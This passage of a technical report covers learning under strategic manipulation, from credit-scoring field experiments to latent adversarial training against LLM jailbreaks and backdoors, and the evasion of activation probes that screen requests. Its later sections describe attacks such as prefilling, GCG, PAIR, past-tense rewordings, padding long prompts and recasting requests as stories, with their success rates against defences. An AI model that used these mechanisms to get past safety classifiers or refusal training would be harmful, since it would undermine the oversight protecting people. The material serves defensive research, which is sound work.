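$$\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}} \text{error}_c(\hat\beta)\ \le\ \min_\beta\max_{c\in\mathcal{C}} R_c(\beta) + \text{a remainder}$$

where $R_c$ is a version of the hinge loss that allows for people's movement, plus a penalty on the quantity in the formula above. The remainder shrinks as the number of training examples and rounds grows.

This theorem requires a set $\mathcal{C}$ that contains the true cost, rather than the true cost itself. It also assumes that costs have the specified form, that people choose their best response, and that there is an upper limit on how far they will go. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture but do not prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the true cost moves away from $\mathcal{C}$. Their results are entirely theoretical, so nobody has yet shown how the algorithm would perform on real applicants.

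### When the perturbation set itself is unknown

A malware analyst may not know which feature vectors an attacker can reach, let alone how much effort each would take. As described earlier, every class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable when the perturbation set is known. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) instead assumes access to an attack oracle, a procedure that takes any classifier and any example and either returns a successful attack or correctly confirms that none exists.

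The simplest algorithm from Montasser and colleagues goes through the training examples, queries the oracle for an attack on each, and updates the classifier whenever the oracle finds one. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack. The retraining loop of Li and colleagues works similarly, but its guarantee covers only the training examples. Montasser and colleagues also guarantee a low robust risk on new cases from the same distribution, if some classifier in the class has zero robust risk.

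The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some classifier in the class fits them all. For example, a class of 1,024 filters, each blocking messages that score above a different cut-off, has Littlestone dimension 10, because a learner can guess so that every mistake rules out at least half of the remaining cut-offs. If the cut-off can be any real number, the dimension is infinite, because the opponent can always pick another score between the highest one allowed so far and the lowest one blocked.

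Montasser and colleagues prove that a class is learnable with only an attack oracle if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The class of cut-offs on a continuous scale has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so it is learnable when the perturbation set is known but not when the learner has only the oracle.

Someone still has to build the oracle, and a perfect one needs the perturbation set programmed into it, so its designer must know the set even though the learning algorithm doesn't. If the oracle is an imperfect attack tool, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee a low error only against future attacks by the same tool, and only if the tool doesn't learn or adapt. Such a guarantee may be of little use. The Android detectors, for example, resisted APG but not REPLICANT.

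They also consider a defender who faces a live attacker and updates the classifier after each successful attack. If some classifier in the class resists every attack, the number of successful attacks is at most the class's Littlestone dimension, which is 10 in the example. This holds for any perturbation set and any strategy, even one that changes over time. But after each successful attack, the defender has to learn the correct label before the next attack. A lender who discovers a default a year later may already have repeated the same mistake thousands of times.

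### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in developing countries increasingly use phone records to judge borrowers who have no credit history, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how costly such habits are to change. They recruited 1,557 people in Kenya and built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them rewards.

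Their model assumes that each extra unit of change costs more than the one before. If $d$ is the change in a person's behaviour, it costs $\tfrac12 d^\top C_i d$, where the matrix $C_i$ describes how hard each behaviour is for person $i$ to change. Under a linear rule with weights β, a person who normally behaves as $x_i$ will move to $x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta$. For example, suppose texts and calls both have a weight of 2, with cost parameters of 0.5 for texts and 4 for calls. The person then sends 4 more texts but makes only half a call more. The researchers choose the weights that predict best after people have moved:

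$$\min_\beta \sum_i \Big(y_i - \beta\cdot\big(x_i + C_i^{-1}\beta\big)\Big)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the characteristic that the rule should predict, such as income. A designer who uses only features that seem impossible to fake in effect assumes that some features are infinitely costly to manipulate and the rest cost nothing. Björkegren and colleagues point out that people can change most behaviours at some cost, so a feature that is moderately hard to manipulate can still be useful.

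To estimate the costs, the researchers offered participants payments for randomly assigned changes, such as making more calls in a week or receiving fewer texts. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, which depend on other people. Participants manipulated texts more than calls, which are more expensive. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple averages.

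The researchers then tested complete decision rules. They offered some participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, and offered others the same for seeming intelligent. They also varied how much participants knew about the rule. Across a range of such tasks, the rules that allowed for manipulation were more accurate than standard ones. Making the rule public reduced the predictive performance of standard machine learning by 23% on average. With the new method, the loss was about 8%. (These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, which now has the title *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).)

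This evidence is better than most in the field because real people tried to fool the rules for money. The estimated costs can't have been exactly right for every participant, but the method still helped. It could also beat the alternatives in simulations when the assumed costs were wrong for some people. These findings are consistent with Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's impossibility result, because that result concerns populations chosen to make the error in assumed costs as harmful as possible.

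The method still assumes people will behave after deployment as they did in the experiment. A loan may be worth far more than 1,000 shillings, and someone could write an app that sends texts automatically, which would make the measured cost of a text out of date. The model also leaves out behaviours that themselves affect the outcome, so a lender can't use it to tell whether a change is gaming or improvement. Phone users may agree to take part in such an experiment, but malware authors have little reason to reveal their costs.

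### The price of a wide family

Critics usually object that worst-case training against a wide family of attackers makes the classifier too cautious to use. If the strong attacker in the two-rule example appears only 1% of the time, rule A errs on 5.55% of cases and rule B on 15.1%. Worst-case training still selects B, which makes nearly three times as many mistakes in order to guard against a rare event. The problem is worse for the lender, because if applicants might raise their scores by anything from 10 to 25 points, every threshold misclassifies half of them for some increase in that range. The theorem would still hold, but no classifier could have a useful guarantee.

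The best reply is that the defender chooses the family and can calculate how many errors its width adds before deployment. If the lender can narrow the range to between 10 and 15 points, any threshold above 60 and up to 65 makes no errors anywhere in that range. An experiment like the one in Kenya could justify such a range without determining the exact cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld likewise advise making the set broad enough to contain the true cost but no broader than necessary.

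Another reason for caution in security is that the probability of a strong attack can depend on which rule the defender chooses. If a company installs rule A because it thinks strong attackers are rare, it gives weak attackers a reason to become strong. A defender should therefore hesitate to rely on a low $p$ estimated under a different rule. This argument is weaker when people can't easily reduce the effort that manipulation takes, such as the effort of getting others to call them.

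With a narrower family, applicants' real behavior is also more likely to fall outside the range the lender planned for. With a threshold of 62, the lender makes no mistakes if applicants can raise their scores by at least 7 points but less than 17. Below 7, no good borrower can reach the threshold, and at 17 every bad borrower can. In both cases the error jumps from zero to 50%. Real scores are more spread out, so the error would normally rise more gradually. Before relying on the guarantee, the lender should simulate responses slightly outside the chosen range to see how fast the error rises.

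## Does the same hold for features that a neural network learns itself?

Engineers chose most of the features described so far, such as the words in an email or the objects in a PDF. A neural network also computes its own features. It processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. If we cut the network at one layer, the part before the cut is a feature map $f$ and the part after it is a classifier $g$, so the output for an input $x$ is $g(f(x))$.

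A defender can therefore perturb the activations during training instead of the input. This method, latent adversarial training, raises the question of whether resisting altered features also protects against altered inputs. In malware detection, resisting altered feature vectors often failed to protect against altered files. Here, however, training changes the feature map as well as the classifier.

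### Training against altered activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, begin by choosing a layer. For each training example, they compute the activations at that layer and search for a change δ, no longer than ε, that gives the highest loss when added to them. The search uses gradients, as ordinary adversarial training does. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations, and training adjusts the weights on both sides of the cut to reduce the loss:

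$$\min_{\theta_1,\theta_2}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

This version is untargeted, because the simulated attacker will settle for any wrong output. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version for language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Companies train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and a prompt that gets past the training is called a jailbreak. Each of Sheshadri's training examples consists of a request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$. The search looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

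$$\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\ \tilde y_i\big)$$

Training then makes the model more likely to refuse, and less likely to give the harmful answer, under that change. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, with a separate limit for each, and only at the tokens of the request. They also trained on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

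The perturbation set is a ball of radius ε around the activations of each training input. The ball represents the changes that unknown inputs might cause in the activations. Casper and colleagues say they don't expect a real attacker to change the activations directly.

### Protection without a list of attacks

The Android detectors described earlier lost most of their protection when the attacker obtained code that training hadn't included. Latent adversarial training doesn't require a list of what the attacker might use. Casper and colleagues argue that a network represents its input more abstractly in later layers, so a failure that is hard to trigger by searching through inputs may be easier to trigger by changing the activations. If many different inputs cause the same failure through similar activations, training against those activations should protect the network from all of those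 inputs.

They tested this on networks with planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. They planted eight in an image classifier, trained it further on clean data, and measured its accuracy on unaltered images, images with the triggers, and images altered by 18 kinds of attack that training hadn't used. They summarised the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness as the area under a curve. Perturbing activations improved this area 68% more than perturbing pixels did, both for the new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a small patch. For backdoors triggered by natural features of an image, the advantage was only 1.5%.

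The advantage was also small, about 1%, for a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries. For text, the alternative to perturbing activations was to perturb embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the start of the network, because nobody can change a word by a small amount. With the language model Llama-2-7B, perturbing activations removed backdoors better than perturbing embeddings on one dataset and worse on another. Every kind of training made a backdoor stronger in some runs.

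Sheshadri and colleagues tested actual jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B. The table shows how often each attack succeeded before additional training, after ordinary refusal training, and after refusal training that perturbed both embeddings and hidden layers.

| Attack | Untreated | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Request rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
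| Answer already begun (prefilling) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimised text added to the request (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

On the older Llama-2-7B, they compared their method with R2D2, which trains on altered text. Their method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network. Perturbing hidden layers explains only part of this advantage, since perturbing embeddings alone needed the same computation and cut the PAIR attack's success rate to 3.0%, against 6.5% for R2D2.

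The best evidence for the argument comes from their backdoor experiments, in which they trained without knowing the triggers. One model's answers scored −12.9 for harmlessness when the trigger was present. Ordinary training raised the score to −8.7, and latent adversarial training raised it to 2.7, with almost no loss when the trigger was absent. The defender still had to supply examples of harmful text, so the method requires knowing the unwanted output instead of the attack.

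### Activations that no input produces

A ball of activations can differ from the set of changes an attacker can make. Suppose a layer computes two features from a message: the number of suspicious words it contains (out of two) and whether it contains both. A message with one of the words has activations (1, 0), one with neither has (0, 0), and one with both has (2, 1). A ball of radius 0.5 around (1, 0) contains infinitely many points, but (1, 0) is the only one that a message can produce. Adding the second word moves the activations by about 1.4, which is outside the ball. A radius of 1.5 would include that message, but it would also include (0, 0), so the classifier would have to classify messages with neither word the same way.

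Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, examine the first of these mismatches in language models. Prompts are made of discrete tokens, so they are countable, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. Almost every point in a ball therefore corresponds to no prompt. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the activations that result when researchers shift them to change a model's behaviour. In three models, they searched for prompts that reproduce shifted activations and found none.

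The theorem concerns only exact matches, but an attacker doesn't need an exact match. A prompt that produces activations very close to a harmful point in the ball will probably have much the same effect. The experiments found no close match either, but nobody can search all prompts.

Casper and colleagues see the unreachable points as an advantage because they might reveal failures that no known input triggers. But training against them can also make a model refuse too much. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival method, states that latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Sheshadri's Llama-3-8B, trained this way, still answered 99.8% of a set of harmless requests, so the damage evidently depends on how researchers train the model and which requests they use to test it.

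The radius is also hard to choose. In a simple network, training could double all the activations at a layer and halve the next layer's weights. The outputs would stay the same, but a ball of fixed radius would be half as large relative to the activations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no principled way to set the radius and that results depend heavily on the choice of layer.

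### Inputs that leave the ball

The second mismatch is more serious for a defender. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model may resist an elaborately optimised prompt but still answer the same request when it is written in the past tense or in another language. These rewordings are natural text, but they can be very different from any training prompt.

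Hu and colleagues used five attacks to test several treated versions of Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. One attack uses a second language model to write natural-sounding prompts that would plausibly come before a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that each model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Natural prompts | Any of the five | Harmless requests answered |
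|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Embeddings | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Natural prompts and embeddings | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Latent adversarial training greatly reduced the success of the two older attacks but hardly affected that of the natural prompts. The treated model also answered about a third fewer harmless requests than the untreated one.

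Hu and colleagues had already removed the limit on distance when they trained on embeddings, so a larger ball would not help. In principle, the perturbation set contained every prompt of the same length. But the search started from a small number of training prompts and evidently didn't find the kind of change that the natural prompts make. For prompts of that length, the failure therefore came from a weak search rather than from an edit missing from the perturbation set.

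Their own method, in the last row, uses many more starting points, because it generates natural prompts for each harmful answer and perturbs the embeddings of those prompts. When they increased the number of prompts per answer from 1 to 16, the natural-prompt attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. This test is biased towards their method, because the training prompts and the attack come from the same kind of generator. The 94% result against latent adversarial training doesn't have this bias.

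*MixAT* (2025) describes a similar remedy, which centres the balls on paraphrases of harmful requests. Against another model, Zephyr-7B, at least one of seven attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time after training on perturbed embeddings of the original requests, 77.5% after training on paraphrases alone, and 15% after training on perturbed paraphrases. However, when Hu and colleagues tested a version of MixAT on Llama-3-8B, their natural prompts succeeded 77% of the time. So the balls protect against small changes to the prompts they are centred on, but the defender still has to think of those prompts.

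### Classifiers that read activations

AI companies also use activations to detect dangerous requests. Their classifiers, called probes, use a language model's activations as features and leave the model unchanged. The simplest probe is linear, like the spam filters at the start of this report.

The main attraction of a probe is that it needs little extra computation, because it reuses numbers that the main model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a report from Anthropic, instead describes separate language models that process the text of each conversation and add 23.7% to the computation needed to run the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, estimates that a linear probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

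Their probe produces a score for every token, because it has to stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. The training labels, however, apply to whole conversations. If a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same words, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, to give $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, and weight the loss $\ell_t$ at each position by

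$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_{s}}}, \qquad \text{total loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t$$

A position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe therefore incurs only a small penalty for treating the shared opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation.

Users adapt to such classifiers, and activations can be manipulated. Cunningham and colleagues prepare for this by training on harmful and harmless conversations, without perturbing activations, and then paying people to look for jailbreaks. Every activation in training therefore comes from real text, which avoids the first mismatch but not the second, since new jailbreaks may not resemble the training examples. They also score each answer together with the request, because attackers had evaded older classifiers with answers that looked innocent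 on their own.

The final system uses the probe to check every conversation, sends suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and combines that classifier's score with the probe's. The table compares this system with earlier designs. A serious vulnerability is a jailbreak that obtains detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

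| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

There is good evidence that the probe saves a lot of computation. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent only about 5.5% of conversations to the second classifier. The evidence that the probe system is more robust is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the two text classifiers, testers making 198,000 attempts would still have found one vulnerability or none about half the time. Testers in the paid programme found no jailbreak for the two-classifier system that answered all eight questions in full detail, but experts outside the programme later found jailbreaks that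 worked on most questions. The probe system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, which is substantial but doesn't rule out similar discoveries later.

### Long prompts and harmless experts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates for Google DeepMind's probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model given the same prompts to classify. The first two rows show the rates of false alarms, and the others show the rates of missed attacks.

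| Type of prompt | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe takes the mean of its scores over all tokens. If 100 tokens of a dangerous request score +5 and 900,000 tokens of computer code score −1, the mean is almost exactly −1. Spammers have long added innocent words to their messages for the same effect, on a smaller scale. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Text added after the request can't lower that maximum, much as extra strings can't lower the score in Herzog's monotone malware detector.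 This guarantee doesn't cover text placed before the request, because a language model's activations at each token depend on all earlier tokens.

Taking a maximum over a long prompt also creates more chances for a false alarm. One of Kramár's other probes, which computes several scores for each token and keeps the highest value of each, wrongly flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe.

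The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifiers. Using the probe for the easy cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues admit that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. The selected probe missed 42.5% of the stories in the last row, and this may understate the problem because another model wrote each story in a single attempt, with no feedback from the probe.

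False alarm rates can also be much higher than these figures. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmful and one legitimate, such as spreading malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes had separated harmful from harmless requests well on broader data, but with the threshold from that data, a probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. The probe had presumably learned to recognise dangerous subjects, which predict harmful intent in the broader data but are a spurious feature here.

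Kramár's team included harmless security questions in training, which may be why their selected probe flagged only 6.7% of such questions. More of these examples should help when the person's intent is clear from the wording. But a security analyst and a criminal can send exactly the same prompt, which produces the same activations in the model.
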